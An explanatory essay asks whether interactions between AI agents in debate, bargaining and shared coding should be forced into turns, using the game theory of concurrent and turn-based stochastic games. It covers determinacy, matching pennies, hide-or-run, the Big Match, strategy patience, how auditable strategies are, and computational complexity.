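# Should interactions between AI systems be forced into turns so that they can be analysed?

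## What does it mean to make AI systems take turns?

When two or more AI systems interact, someone has to choose a protocol, which is the set of rules for who may speak or act, when, and what each participant sees beforehand. Participants can move one after another, as in chess, or all at once, as in rock–paper–scissors. In game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, these are different kinds of game. Computer scientists use games to model software that has to cope with an unpredictable environment, and they have studied turn-based games more, largely because those are easier to reason about. Designers of AI systems now choose between turns and simultaneous moves whenever they connect two models.

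Turn-taking comes up in debate, for example, where two models argue for opposite answers to a question and a judge, either a person or a weaker model, decides which answer to believe. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate for three rounds, with speeches of at most 100 words. In each round, both copies wrote at the same time, working only from the transcript of earlier rounds.

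AI agents can also take turns when they bargain. In *Project Deal* (2026), a week-long office market run by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, AI agents haggled over employees' real belongings. The system looped through the agents at random and let each one post an item, make an offer or close a deal. One seller's agent asked for 75 dollars for a worn folding bike, the buyer's agent offered 55, and they settled on 65.

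AI systems can also interact through shared work. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes sixteen agents writing one large program with no agent in charge. Each worked on its own copy of the files and merged its changes into the common version when it was ready. The changes often conflicted, and at one stage every agent was fixing the same bug and overwriting the others' fixes.

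(The word "debate" needs some care. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) keeps debate before a judge apart from methods in which several models discuss a problem in a round-robin and then vote. Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, reviewed 141 studies of debate among AI agents and counted roughly a dozen interacting design decisions in any one set-up. Researchers often leave these implicit, which makes results hard to compare. The order of speaking is one of them.)

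### What each participant sees

In a turn-based protocol, only one participant chooses at each step, and the others see the choice before they act. In a concurrent protocol, which many writers call simultaneous, participants choose at the same step without seeing each other's choices. An asynchronous protocol has no fixed order or common clock, and participants handle messages as they arrive.

Whether players take turns depends on what they know when they decide, not on when they act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* gives the example of two competing firms planning marketing campaigns. One may commit to its plan months before the other, but if neither knows the other's plan when it decides, they are playing a simultaneous game. Chess also becomes a simultaneous game if the players sit in separate rooms and call out their moves without hearing each other.

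Two language models in a debate speak simultaneously if neither sees the other's speech before producing its own, even if the server generates one speech a full minute before the other. If the program pastes the earlier speech into the later debater's prompt, that debater has moved second. *The impact of multi-agent debate protocols on debate quality* (2026) separates two of its protocols on this basis. In one, agents see messages from the current round, while in the other they see only messages from the previous round. The difference can be a single line of code, and a designer could easily write it without thinking of it as a choice between two games.

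Hiding the earlier message is easy when one program runs both agents. It is harder when the agents have different owners, because whoever sends last can read what has already arrived. The usual remedy is a commit–reveal procedure, in which each party commits to a hidden choice before anyone reveals theirs. Players of the board game Diplomacy do this on paper by writing down their orders and then revealing them together.

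Most real protocols are mixtures. Carro and colleagues' debates were concurrent within a round and open between rounds. *Project Deal* was closer to a turn-based game in which chance picked the next mover, though each agent also held private instructions about prices. Carlini's agents worked asynchronously, but the way they claimed tasks imposed some order. An agent claimed a task by writing a "lock" file to a shared folder, and if two agents tried to claim the same one, the version-control software forced the later agent to pick something else.

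The vocabulary is not settled either. *Beyond Optimality* (Asadi, Brice and Henzinger, 2026) describes players in turn-based games as playing "asynchronously", but engineers of distributed systems use the word to mean nearly the opposite. The engineers' sense is more useful for AI agents, because agents like Carlini's don't take turns.

### States, strategies and value

To analyse a protocol, theorists first simplify it into a game, and the standard model is the stochastic game. *The Computational Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Asadi and Chatterjee, 2026) sets out a version with a finite set of states, a set of actions for each of two players, and a transition function. When the players choose actions a and b in state s, the function gives the probability of each possible next state. The next state is drawn at random from those probabilities, and the process repeats without end.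 The state might be the transcript so far in a debate, or the current offer in a negotiation.

Turn-based games are a special case of concurrent games. *Turn-Based Qualitative Solution of Concurrent Parity Games* (Chatterjee, de Alfaro and Henzinger, 2008) defines a game as turn-based if at every state at most one player has more than one move available. Any general method for concurrent games therefore also works for turn-based ones, so the concurrent problem is at least as hard in the worst case.

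A payoff depends on the whole course of play. It might be 1 if play ever reaches some target state and 0 otherwise, or the long-run average of the rewards collected. A game is zero-sum if one player's gain is the other's loss, as in a debate where the judge names a single winner. It is general-sum if the players' interests may partly coincide. The bike sale was general-sum because the two agents had opposing interests on the price, but both preferred a deal at 65 dollars to no deal.

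Players have perfect information when each knows all earlier moves, and everything else relevant, before choosing. A concurrent game cannot have perfect information in this strict sense, because each player chooses without knowing the other's current choice. Chatterjee and Henzinger use the term more loosely in *A Survey of Stochastic ω-Regular Games*, for games in which both players always know the current state.

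A strategy is a complete rule for playing: it covers every history that might come up. A pure strategy always picks a definite move. A mixed strategy picks moves at random with chosen probabilities. Write σ for a strategy of player 1, who wants a high payoff, and τ for a strategy of player 2, who wants a low one. A zero-sum game has a value when

$$\sup_\sigma \inf_\tau \mathbb{E}^{\sigma,\tau}[\text{payoff}] \;=\; \inf_\tau \sup_\sigma \mathbb{E}^{\sigma,\tau}[\text{payoff}].$$

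On the left, player 1 chooses the strategy whose worst case, given player 2's most damaging reply, is least bad. On the right, the roles are exchanged. ("Sup" and "inf" are the maximum and minimum, allowing for cases where players can only come arbitrarily close to them.) If the two sides are equal, that number is the game's value, the expected result that player 1 can guarantee, or very nearly guarantee, and that player 2 can prevent player 1 from exceeding. Determinacy means that a game has a winner under best play or, in the weaker sense, a value.

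### Matching pennies

The stock example is matching pennies, which Bordais, Bouyer and Le Roux (2021), in *From Local to Global Determinacy in Concurrent Graph Games*, cite as a game where neither side has a winning strategy. Two players each show heads or tails. One of them, the matcher, gets 1 if the coins match and 0 if they differ, and the opponent gets the reverse. (The payoffs add up to 1 instead of 0. Subtracting 1/2 from each makes the game zero-sum in the literal sense and changes nothing about how to play.)

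If the matcher has to show its coin first, the opponent sees it and shows the other face, so the matcher gets 0 every time. Tossing the coin doesn't help, because the opponent sees how it landed before choosing. If the opponent goes first, the matcher copies the face it sees and gets 1 every time.

If both players instead show their choices at the same time, a matcher who plays heads with probability p has an expected payoff of p against heads and 1 − p against tails. The matcher can guarantee only the smaller of these, which is largest, at 1/2, when p = 1/2. The opponent can hold the matcher to 1/2 by playing heads with probability 1/2 too, so the value of the game is 1/2.

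On the left side of the value equation, player 1 fixes σ and player 2 replies knowing the probabilities in σ but not how the coin lands. This differs from a turn-based game in which player 1 moves first, because there player 2 sees the move itself. If only pure strategies are allowed, the left side for matching pennies is 0 and the right side is 1, the same as the results of the two turn-based versions. Allowing random strategies makes the two sides equal, provided the draw stays hidden until the other player has chosen. An AI agent could therefore give its opponent a copy of its code and still expect 1/2 in the concurrent game, as long as the opponent cannot predict the random draw. If the agent moved first in full view, it would get 0 even if its code stayed secret.

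In some concurrent games, a player has no optimal strategy. Asadi and colleagues retell a standard example in which Ada has a single snowball and Bertrand hides behind a rock, hoping to get home dry. In each round, Ada throws or waits while Bertrand hides or runs. Suppose he runs with a small probability ε in every round. If Ada throws, she hits him only if he runs in that round, which has probability ε. If she never throws, he eventually gets home. By making ε small enough, he can bring his chance of getting home dry as close to 1 as he likes, so the game's value, measured as that chance, is 1. Yet no strategy gives him probability 1 against everything Ada might do, because she might throw in any round in which he might run.

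An ε-optimal strategy guarantees the value to within ε. Bertrand has one for every positive ε, but no optimal strategy. Making the players take turns would remove the puzzle, but the result would depend on who went first. If Bertrand sees Ada's choice before making his own, he runs when she waits and always gets home. If she sees his choice first, she holds on to the snowball until he runs.

### What "analysable" can mean

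People who say turn-based protocols are easier to analyse may mean any of four things, and a protocol can do well on one and badly on another.

The most basic benefit of taking turns is that the game often has an outcome under best play. Determinacy theorems guarantee one for wide classes of turn-based games, whereas matching pennies, in which players move simultaneously, has none if they use only pure strategies. This outcome predicts what will happen only if both sides play well, which is a strong assumption about language models. But an agent that follows an optimal strategy gets at least the game's value, however well or badly its opponent plays.

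Someone must also be able to compute that outcome. Chess has a definite result under best play, but we can't tell from this whether White wins. Computer scientists classify problems by how the time or memory needed to solve them grows with the length of the input, which here is the written description of the game. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of that length, such as its square or cube. NP is the class in which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, even if the proof is hard to find. In NP ∩ coNP, both "yes" and "no" answers have such proofs; for a game, the proof might be a good strategy for one player or the other. PSPACE is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, however long it takes. It contains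 the other three classes.

*A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games* (Lu, Xiao and Fang, 2026) cites an OpenAI preprint of October 2026 that gives a quasipolynomial algorithm for turn-based stochastic games with long-run average payoffs. On an input of length L, it takes about $2^{O((\log L)^2)}$ steps, which is between polynomial and exponential. Roughly, ignoring the hidden constants, a cubic algorithm needs about a billion steps on an input of 1,024 bits, the quasipolynomial one about 10³⁰, and an exponential one about 10³⁰⁸. The bound is a large theoretical advance, but it doesn't by itself guarantee that the algorithm is fast enough to use in practice. In November, Asadi and Chatterjee proved that for concurrent games too, deciding whether the value lies clearly above or clearly below a given threshold is in NP ∩ coNP.

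"Analysable" can also describe the strategies themselves. Chatterjee and Henzinger use "structural complexity" to mean how much randomness and how much memory of past play a strategy needs. The simplest strategy is a table with one definite move for each state, which an auditor can check line by line. Asadi and Chatterjee recount that near-optimal play in some concurrent games, by contrast, requires probabilities so small that writing them down takes exponential space. They can shrink like 1 over $2^{2^n}$ as the number of states n grows, which at n = 10 is already a decimal with some 300 zeros after the point. Nobody could feasibly watch an agent long enough to tell whether it makes such a move at the right rate.

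The last sense, that bad states can be ruled out, may matter most for safety work. A designer may not care who wins an exchange so long as it never reaches a state where, say, an agent has wiped the shared files. Chatterjee and Henzinger distinguish three strengths of winning, which carry over directly to avoiding a bad state. A strategy may avoid it surely, meaning that no behaviour of the other side can lead there. It may avoid it almost surely, meaning with probability 1. Or, as in Bertrand's case, there may only be a family of strategies that get arbitrarily close to probability 1, so somebody has to choose an acceptable margin and justify it.

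### The same protocol or a different one

Turns tend to help on all four counts. When a game has perfect information and must end after a known number of moves, an analyst can start from the final outcomes and work backwards, choosing the best move at each point for the player whose turn it is. This method, called backward induction, needs no randomness. Asadi and colleagues attribute the historical preference for turn-based games to such "convenient properties".

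They also say that concurrent games are the better model for systems whose parts act in step with one another, and Chatterjee and Henzinger call the restriction to turns limiting for the same reason. The general objection to turns is that alternation simplifies a protocol partly by changing it into a different one. In matching pennies, a designer who imposes an order changes the matcher's payoff from 1/2 to 0 if the matcher moves first, or to 1 if the matcher moves second, before either player has made a decision. The new game is trivial to solve, but it is not equivalent to the old one for the matcher.

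Sequentialization means replacing simultaneous moves with moves in a fixed order. It can change the real protocol or only a model of it, and how serious the effects are depends on which. Bordais and colleagues define the sequential version of a game as the one in which a chosen player acts first at every state and the other acts second. An analyst can study that version while the real agents still move simultaneously. This is safe in a single exchange where one side has a move that wins against every reply, since the order then doesn't affect who wins. It fails in matching pennies, where the model gives a player a winning probability of 0 or 1, depending on who moves first, but the real probability is 1/2 when both agents play optimally.

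Changing the real protocol avoids this mismatch, because the agents then play the same game that the analyst solved. It also gives one agent the last word in each round. Carro and colleagues kept their debates simultaneous for that reason, citing earlier evidence that a judge who hears speeches in sequence can favour the second speaker.

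## What does alternation guarantee about the outcome?

Moving last can be an unfair advantage, but in a turn-based game an analyst can work out in advance how large it is. When two players with opposite interests take turns and see every move, the game has a definite result under best play for nearly any rule about who wins. When they move at the same time, only a weaker guarantee holds.

### Working back from the end

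Two players take turns removing one or two counters from a pile of ten, and whoever takes the last counter wins. A player facing one or two counters can win immediately by taking them all. If both play correctly, a player facing three loses, because either move leaves the opponent one or two. A player facing four or five wins by leaving three, and a player facing six loses because either move leaves four or five. The pattern repeats, so the player to move loses at every multiple of three and wins everywhere else. The first player can therefore win from ten by taking one counter and leaving nine.

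The same procedure proves that any turn-based game has a winner under best play, provided it always ends within some fixed number of moves and has no draws:

1. Mark each final position with the player who has won there.
2. Step back one move at a time. Where player 1 is to move, write "1" if at least one move leads to a position marked 1. Otherwise every move leads to a position marked 2, so write "2". Where player 2 is to move, do the reverse.
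3. Stop at the starting position. The player whose mark stands there wins by always moving to a position with the same mark. Such a move always exists on that player's turn, and the opponent has no move that escapes.

For games with draws or points, the analyst writes payoffs instead of marks, taking the largest at player 1's positions, the smallest at player 2's and the average wherever chance decides. The best strategies still contain no randomness.

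The proof depends on players seeing the moves already made. In a game of one move each, "player 1 can win" means that some move x beats every reply y. If that is false, then for every x there is a reply y that stops player 1. Since player 2 sees x before choosing y, player 2 has a winning strategy. If the players choose at the same time, player 2 needs a single y that works against every x, which is a much stronger requirement. In matching pennies, neither player has a move that wins against every move the other could make.

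### Play with no last round

Some protocols have no agreed end. For instance, agents that maintain a service may run until someone switches them off. Theorists treat such play as infinite, so it has no final positions to work back from.

Gale and Stewart, in *Infinite Games with Perfect Information* (1953), proved that one player has a winning strategy in any infinite turn-based game where a win for one of the players always shows after finitely many moves. Suppose an attacker moves first and wins by ever corrupting a file, while a defender wins by preventing this forever. If the attacker has no winning strategy at the start, then after any opening move the defender has a reply that still leaves the attacker without one. Otherwise the attacker could have forced a win by making that opening move. The defender can keep choosing such replies, so the file stays intact. In a turn-based game without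 chance, then, either the attacker can force a given bad state or the defender can prevent it forever.

Gale and Stewart also used the axiom of choice to construct an infinite game in which neither player has a winning strategy. In 1975 Donald Martin proved that one player must have a winning strategy whenever the winning condition is a Borel set, which roughly means a set built up from conditions that can be checked after finitely many moves. Practically any requirement an engineer would write down qualifies, including "every request eventually gets an answer". The winning strategy is pure, though Chatterjee and Henzinger point out that it may need infinite memory.

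Chance weakens this guarantee even when players take turns. If a coin toss decides the game, neither player can be certain of winning, so the analyst can find the game's value but not a guaranteed winner. But in every turn-based stochastic game with finitely many states and a parity condition, both players have optimal strategies that are pure and memoryless, meaning that they specify one move for each state and ignore how play got there. A parity condition gives each state a whole number and makes player 1 the winner if the smallest number that recurs forever is even. For example, to require that a service keep returning to a healthy state, one numbers the healthy states 0 and the rest 1. Engineers can put most standard requirements for never-ending systems into this form by adding states.

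A player who controls 20 states with two moves at each has about a million strategies that fix one move for each state, and at least one of them does as well as any other strategy. Chatterjee, de Alfaro and Henzinger (2008) point out in *Strategy Improvement for Concurrent Safety Games* that algorithms for turn-based games with simple goals always stop because there are finitely many of these strategies.

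The guarantee can fail if the number of states is infinite. Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues (2024), in *Strategy Complexity of Büchi and Transience Objectives in Concurrent Stochastic Games*, built a turn-based game in which one player walks along an endless row of states and steps off wherever it likes. Stepping off at state i carries a risk of at most 2⁻ⁱ of losing for good. Going a little further is always safer, but walking forever also loses, so there is no best place to stop. The player has to make this choice again and again, and if its strategy has finite memory, the opponent can push its chance of winning as close to 0 as they like.

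This matters for language models because the natural "state" of a conversation is the whole transcript, and without a length limit there are infinitely many possible transcripts. A limit solves this in principle. Carro and colleagues' debates, with three rounds of 100-word speeches, have only finitely many possible transcripts, though far too many to list.

### What survives when players move together

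In 1998 Martin proved a counterpart to his 1975 theorem for games with simultaneous moves. Such a game has a value if each player has finitely many moves at every step and the winning condition is a Borel set. According to Chatterjee and Henzinger, Martin proved this by turning the game into a turn-based one with more states and applying the 1975 theorem to that.

So determinacy still holds when players move concurrently, but in a weaker form that Bordais and colleagues call "weak determinacy". The analyst gets a probability of winning instead of a definite winner. The players generally need mixed strategies to achieve that probability, and sometimes they can only come close to it.

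de Alfaro, Henzinger and Kupferman, in *Concurrent Reachability Games*, show the loss in two steps, using a pair of snowball games. In one, a thrower aims at the left or right window while the target stands behind one of them, and they repeat this until the snowball hits. Any fixed plan of throws fails, because some plan of dodging avoids every one. If the thrower tosses a coin each round, the target survives k rounds with probability 2⁻ᵏ. A hit therefore comes with probability 1, after two rounds on average. It is still not certain in the strict sense, because an endless run of lucky dodges is possible, although its probability is zero.

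Their other game, hide-or-run, is the one that Ada and Bertrand played earlier. Each round has four possible results:

| | Ada throws | Ada waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Bertrand runs** | he gets hit | he gets home dry |
| **Bertrand hides** | she has no snowball left, so he gets home dry | they play another round |

If Bertrand runs with probability ε in every round, Ada's single throw hits him with probability at most ε, so he gets home dry with probability at least 1 − ε. Ada can't do better by randomizing. If she throws with probability q in each round, her chance of hitting him is

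$$\frac{\varepsilon q}{\varepsilon + q - \varepsilon q},$$

which is largest at q = 1, where it equals ε.

As before, no strategy gives him probability 1, since Ada can save her snowball for the first round when he might run. As ε shrinks, he must also be prepared to stay longer, because if Ada only waits, he needs 1/ε rounds on average.

Turns remove the difficulty, but the value is then 0 if Bertrand moves first in plain view and 1 if he moves second.

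A deadline also removes the difficulty, and it leaves the moves simultaneous. Suppose they stop after k rounds, and Bertrand counts as home if Ada has wasted her snowball. Backward induction still works, except that the analyst has to solve a small simultaneous game at each step instead of picking a single best move. The values satisfy

$$v_k = \frac{1}{2 - v_{k-1}}, \qquad v_0 = 0,$$

which gives k/(k + 1). With r rounds left, Bertrand should run with probability 1/(r + 1). Over 99 rounds he gets home with probability 0.99, and this strategy is exactly optimal. Much of the trouble with concurrent games therefore comes from combining simultaneous moves with an open-ended game.

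It also matters that Bertrand has to get somewhere. If he only had to stay dry, he could hide forever, which is a pure strategy that works whatever Ada does. More generally, de Alfaro and colleagues show that when the requirement is "never enter a bad state", a player who can succeed with probability arbitrarily close to 1 can also succeed with certainty, even with simultaneous moves. If a mixed strategy leaves no chance of reaching a bad state, every move it might pick is safe, so the player can always pick the same one. A designer who can rule out a bad state completely in a concurrent protocol therefore doesn't need turns to do so with a simple strategy. Turns could still help by letting the defender see the attack first, which may make more states avoidable.

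### The Big Match

In hide-or-run, Bertrand at least needs no memory, because he can use the same ε in every round. The Big Match, which Gillette introduced in 1957, is harder. *Stochastic Games with Limited Public Memory* (Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Neyman, 2025) gives the rules. In each round, player 2 picks 0 or 1 and player 1 tries to guess which, scoring a point if right. Play continues normally as long as player 1 guesses 0. The first time player 1 guesses 1, that guess decides the score in every later round. If it is right, player 1 gets a point in each of them, and if it is wrong, player 1 never scores again. Player 1's payoff is the long-run average score per round.

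Player 2 can limit player 1 to at most 1/2 by tossing a coin each round. If both know how many rounds there are, player 1 can guarantee at least 1/2 by guessing 1 with probability 1/(r + 1) when r rounds remain, which is the same formula as Bertrand's.

When the game has no known end, the obvious strategies fail badly. If player 1 guesses 1 with the same positive probability in each round, player 2 can always pick 0, and player 1 will eventually make a wrong guess that fixes the score at zero. A fixed schedule of changing probabilities does no better. If the probabilities add up to infinity, player 2 can again always pick 0, with the same result. If their sum is finite, player 2 can pick 0 until the remaining probabilities add up to almost nothing, then switch permanently to 1. From then on, player 1 will almost certainly guess 0 every round and score nothing.

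Player 1 has to watch the opponent. Renault (2019), in *A tutorial on Zero-sum Stochastic Games*, presents a near-optimal strategy that goes back to Blackwell and Ferguson (1968). Let m be the number of times player 2 has picked 0, minus the number of times player 2 has picked 1. Player 1 fixes a whole number M and guesses 1 with probability

$$\frac{1}{(m + M + 1)^2}.$$

With M = 9, the probability that player 1 gambles starts at 1/100. It falls to 1/400 if player 2 has chosen ten more zeros than ones, because player 1 is then scoring well and has little reason to gamble. It rises to 1/25 if player 2 has chosen five more ones than zeros, and reaches 1 at nine more. Player 1 can bring the guarantee as close to 1/2 as they like by choosing a larger M.

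The count m has no upper limit, so this strategy needs more and more memory as play goes on. Hansen and colleagues proved that the number of memory states can grow much more slowly, like the logarithm of the number of rounds, in any stochastic game with long-run average payoffs. But they also proved that in the Big Match, if player 2 can see player 1's memory, no finite number of memory states guarantees anything above 0. A finite memory can work if it is private and player 1 also knows the round number, although the round number also grows without limit.

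The distinction between public and private memory matters in practice for software. If an agent updates its notes by a fixed rule, an opponent with the transcript and a copy of the agent's code can reconstruct those notes, so the memory is public even if no one publishes it.

Memory also becomes necessary in hide-or-run if Bertrand has to make the trip again and again. If he takes the same risk ε every time, Ada can hit him with probability ε on each trip and is bound to succeed eventually. To keep the total risk below ε, he has to take a smaller risk on each trip, say ε/2 on the first and ε/4 on the second, so he has to count his trips. Kiefer and colleagues proved that for goals that must be reached again and again, a round counter and one extra bit of memory always suffice for near-optimal play. A player with the same kind of goal in a finite turn-based game doesn't need the counter or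 the extra bit.

For the player named in each row, the order of moves has these effects on the value:

| Game | Moves first, in view | Moves second | Moves simultaneously |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies (matcher) | 0 | 1 | 1/2, by tossing a coin |
| Two windows (thrower) | 0 | 1 | 1, by tossing a coin |
| Hide-or-run (Bertrand) | 0 | 1 | 1, but only approached |
| Big Match (player 1) | 0 | 1 | 1/2, but only approached |

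The simultaneous value always lies between the two turn-based ones, because a player can't do worse by hiding their move from the opponent or by seeing the opponent's move. But in all four games the turn-based values are as far apart as they can be, so they don't narrow down the simultaneous value at all.

### Patience

Near-optimal strategies in concurrent games can also require extremely small probabilities. In *Winning concurrent reachability games requires doubly-exponential patience*, Hansen, Koucký and Miltersen measure this by a strategy's patience, which is 1/p, where p is the smallest non-zero probability the strategy uses. A pure strategy has patience 1, and if Bertrand runs one time in a hundred, his strategy has patience 100.

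In their example, Dante is in Purgatory, which has seven terraces. Each day Lucifer hides a penny, heads or tails up, and Dante guesses which. If he is right, he climbs one terrace, or enters Paradise if he is on the seventh. If he wrongly guesses heads, he goes back to the first terrace, and if he wrongly guesses tails, he loses forever. Each terrace is a copy of hide-or-run, with tails as the risky move.

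Dante can reach Paradise with a probability as close to 1 as he likes. Hansen and colleagues give one strategy for reaching it with probability 3/4. Dante guesses tails with probability 1/5 on the top terrace, then, going down, 1/17, 1/257, 1/65,537, about 1 in 4.3 billion, about 1 in 1.8 × 10¹⁹ and, on the first terrace, 2⁻¹²⁸, or about 1 in 3.4 × 10³⁸. Each probability is roughly the square of the one above it. Dante will fall back to the bottom many times before he gets through, so the risk he takes on the lower terraces has to be small even compared with his tiny chance of finishing any one climb.

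To see where the 3/4 comes from, suppose Lucifer always hides heads on the first terrace and tails on the other six. On each attempt Dante loses forever with probability 2⁻¹²⁸ and reaches Paradise with probability 3 × 2⁻¹²⁸. Otherwise he starts again. He therefore eventually reaches Paradise with probability 3/4, but it may take a very long time.

No cleverer strategy avoids this. Hansen and colleagues prove that with n terraces, any strategy that wins with probability at least 1 − ε, for ε below 1/2, must somewhere use a non-zero probability no greater than

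$$\left(\frac{\varepsilon^2}{1-\varepsilon}\right)^{2^{\,n-2}}.$$

The bound holds even if Dante adapts to what Lucifer has done. It is doubly exponential, because n appears in the exponent of an exponent. For seven terraces and ε = 1/4 it equals (1/12)³², about 3 × 10⁻³⁵. (The paper prints 3.4 × 10⁻³⁴, an arithmetic slip that doesn't affect the argument.) Lucifer can then keep Dante in Purgatory for roughly 10²⁵ years. The paper suggests that in practice Dante should toss a fair coin every day, which gives him a 1/128 chance of getting out within a week.

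There is no riddle if the players take turns. Dante reaches Paradise in seven days if he sees the penny before he guesses, but he never gets there if Lucifer hears the guess before placing the penny.

Purgatory is an artificial worst case, and many concurrent games need no randomisation more complicated than a coin toss. It is also lopsided, because Dante can push his chance of escape arbitrarily close to 1 whatever Lucifer does. *Strategy Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games with Safety and Reachability Objectives* (Chatterjee, Hansen and Ibsen-Jensen, 2015) therefore presents a duel in which a coin toss before each attempt decides who tries to escape and who stands guard. Both sides need doubly exponential patience, including the side that only has to keep play out of a target state. This makes the earlier result about bad states less reassuring to a designer. A defender who can rule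 out a bad state completely has a simple strategy, but one who can only make it unlikely may need minute probabilities.

### What an auditor can check

An auditor can read a pure memoryless strategy as a table of moves and use it to calculate the worst that the opponent could do, because only the opponent has any choices left once the table is fixed. Checking whether an agent follows the table is also simple, because one observed move that differs from it proves that the agent does not.

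A single move usually can't show whether a player is following a mixed strategy, so the auditor has to count moves over many visits. To have a 95% chance of seeing a move of probability p at least once, the auditor needs to watch about 3/p visits to the state where it might occur. For Dante's strategy, that means about 15 visits to the top terrace, 200,000 to the fourth and 13 billion to the third. On the first terrace, no amount of observation would distinguish the correct strategy from one that never guesses tails. Yet if Dante never guesses tails there, Lucifer can keep him in Purgatory forever by hiding tails on that terrace every day.

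Reading the code instead of watching the agent helps only if the code is accurate at that scale. The usual random-number function in many programming languages returns a multiple of 2⁻⁵³ between 0 and 1, and a programmer would naturally have Dante guess tails when this number is below the prescribed probability. On the first terrace, the number is below that probability only when it is exactly 0, which has probability 2⁻⁵³. The program therefore takes the fatal risk 2⁷⁵ times as often as it should. It also guesses tails too often on the second terrace, but the excess there is far too small to compensate. Against the Lucifer who hides heads on the first terrace and tails above it, Dante's chance of reaching Paradise falls from 3/4 to about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹. The program would look correct to most reviewers and would pass any practical test.

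The theorems about turns guarantee only that a good table exists, not that a language model will follow it. If the state is the whole transcript, the table also needs a row for every possible conversation. Tables are more promising for smaller parts of a protocol, such as tracking which agent holds the lock on which file. File locks have few possible states, so a designer could write out the full table and have ordinary software refuse any move that isn't in it.

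## Are turn-based protocols easier to compute with?

Systems much larger than a file lock need an algorithm to find a good table of moves. Trying every table soon becomes infeasible, because each additional state with two moves doubles the number of tables.

Until October 2026, nobody had a polynomial-time algorithm for either turn-based or concurrent stochastic games, though the turn-based ones looked easier. Such algorithms now exist for turn-based games, and for approximately solving concurrent games in which every round has some chance of ending play. Turns still make computation easier when an exact answer is needed or when the concurrent game could go on forever.

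### Exact and approximate answers

How hard a game is to solve depends on what the analyst wants to know. The exact problem is to decide whether the game's value is at least some threshold α. The approximation problem is to find a number within ε of the value. Asadi and Chatterjee also treat a gap problem, which is to decide whether the value is at least α + ε or at most α − ε, given that one of these is true. The input gives ε in binary, so 100 more binary digits of accuracy make the input only about 100 bits longer but multiply 1/ε by 2^100. An algorithm whose running time grows in proportion to 1/ε therefore counts as exponential in the length of the input.

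In 1992 Anne Condon showed that the exact problem for turn-based games is in NP ∩ coNP. In Condon's "simple stochastic games", each position belongs to player 1, player 2 or chance, and player 1 wins by reaching a target. If player 1 can win with probability at least 0.7, a table of player 1's moves at each position can prove it, because linear programming (a method for optimising a quantity under linear constraints) quickly finds player 2's best reply. If player 1 can't, a table of player 2's moves can prove that in the same way.

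Turns also keep the game's value short to write down. If both players follow fixed tables, only chance remains, and the winning probabilities solve linear equations. The value is therefore a fraction whose number of digits grows only polynomially with the length of the game's description.

### A snowball fight worth 2 − √2

Simultaneous moves can make the value irrational. Take hide-or-run and add one rule: whenever Bertrand hides and Ada waits, a coin toss decides whether they play another round or night falls and Bertrand loses. Let v be his chance of getting home dry. A quiet round is then worth v/2 to him. If he runs with probability p, he gets home with probability 1 − p when Ada throws, and p + (1 − p)v/2 when she waits. He does best by making these equal, which gives

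$$v = \frac{1}{2 - v/2}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad v^2 - 4v + 2 = 0.$$

The only solution between 0 and 1 is v = 2 − √2, about 0.586, and Bertrand should run with probability √2 − 1 in every round. With turns, the value is still 0 or 1, depending on who moves first.

One square root does no harm, because an analyst can compare 2 − √2 with a threshold by rearranging and squaring. Many square roots are a different matter, and concurrent games can add them up. Let play continue after a quiet round with probability 1 − 1/a instead of 1/2, where a is a whole number above 1. The value becomes (a − √a)/(a − 1). Now let chance first choose one of several such games, with numbers a₁, …, aₙ, picking each with probability proportional to aᵢ − 1. The combined game has the value

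$$\frac{\sum a_i - \sum \sqrt{a_i}}{\sum (a_i - 1)}.$$

Deciding exactly whether this reaches a given threshold is at least as hard as deciding whether a sum of square roots is at most a given whole number.

Sums of square roots can be hard to compare because they can be very close together. √10 + √11 and √5 + √18 both begin 6.478, and longer sums can agree to many more digits. Nobody has proved that a polynomial number of digits is always enough to tell them apart, and Asadi and Chatterjee describe whether the problem is in NP as a long-open question. Etessami and Yannakakis showed in 2008 that comparing the exact value of a concurrent game with a threshold is at least as hard as comparing these sums.

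Asadi and Chatterjee have now raised that lower bound to PosSLP-hardness, which means that a fast exact method for concurrent games would also give a fast method for a problem called PosSLP. The problem is to decide whether a list of steps ends in a positive number, where the list starts from the number 1 and each step adds, subtracts or multiplies two earlier numbers. A hundred steps can produce a number with some 10²⁹ binary digits, too many to work out in full, and nobody knows a polynomial-time shortcut.

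They also improved the upper bound by showing that the exact problem is in ∃ℝ ∩ co-∃ℝ. It can therefore be rephrased as asking either whether some real numbers satisfy a system of polynomial equations and inequalities, or whether all real numbers satisfy such a system. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of results by an unreleased OpenAI model, has an entry headed "Existential–universal real sentences in the counting hierarchy", which is a family of classes inside PSPACE. Existential sentences are a special case, so the exact problem for concurrent games should belong there too. That would still leave it far above anything known to have a fast algorithm.

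### One method for both kinds of game

The order of moves matters less for approximation because of an idea that Lloyd Shapley used in 1953 for discounted games with simultaneous moves. In a discounted game, each round counts for slightly less than the one before, as if play stopped with probability γ after every round.

The analyst guesses the value of every state, then updates the whole list. Where one player moves or chance decides, the analyst takes the largest, smallest or average of the guesses one step ahead, as in backward induction. Where both players move together, the analyst takes the value of that single round, with each possible result scored by the current guesses. The analyst then multiplies this number by 1 − γ and adds any reward for the round to get the new guess. The true values are the only fixed point of this update, f, meaning the only list it leaves unchanged.

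Suppose two lists of guesses differ by at most 0.1 at every state. Their maxima, minima and averages can't differ by more than 0.1 either. Nor can the values of the one-round games, since adding 0.1 to every score adds exactly 0.1 to the value. Multiplying by 1 − γ then shrinks the difference. In symbols,

$$\lVert f(x) - f(y)\rVert_\infty \;\le\; (1-\gamma)\,\lVert x - y\rVert_\infty,$$

where the double bars stand for the largest difference at any one state. Mathematicians call such an f a contraction. It makes no difference to the argument whether the players take turns.

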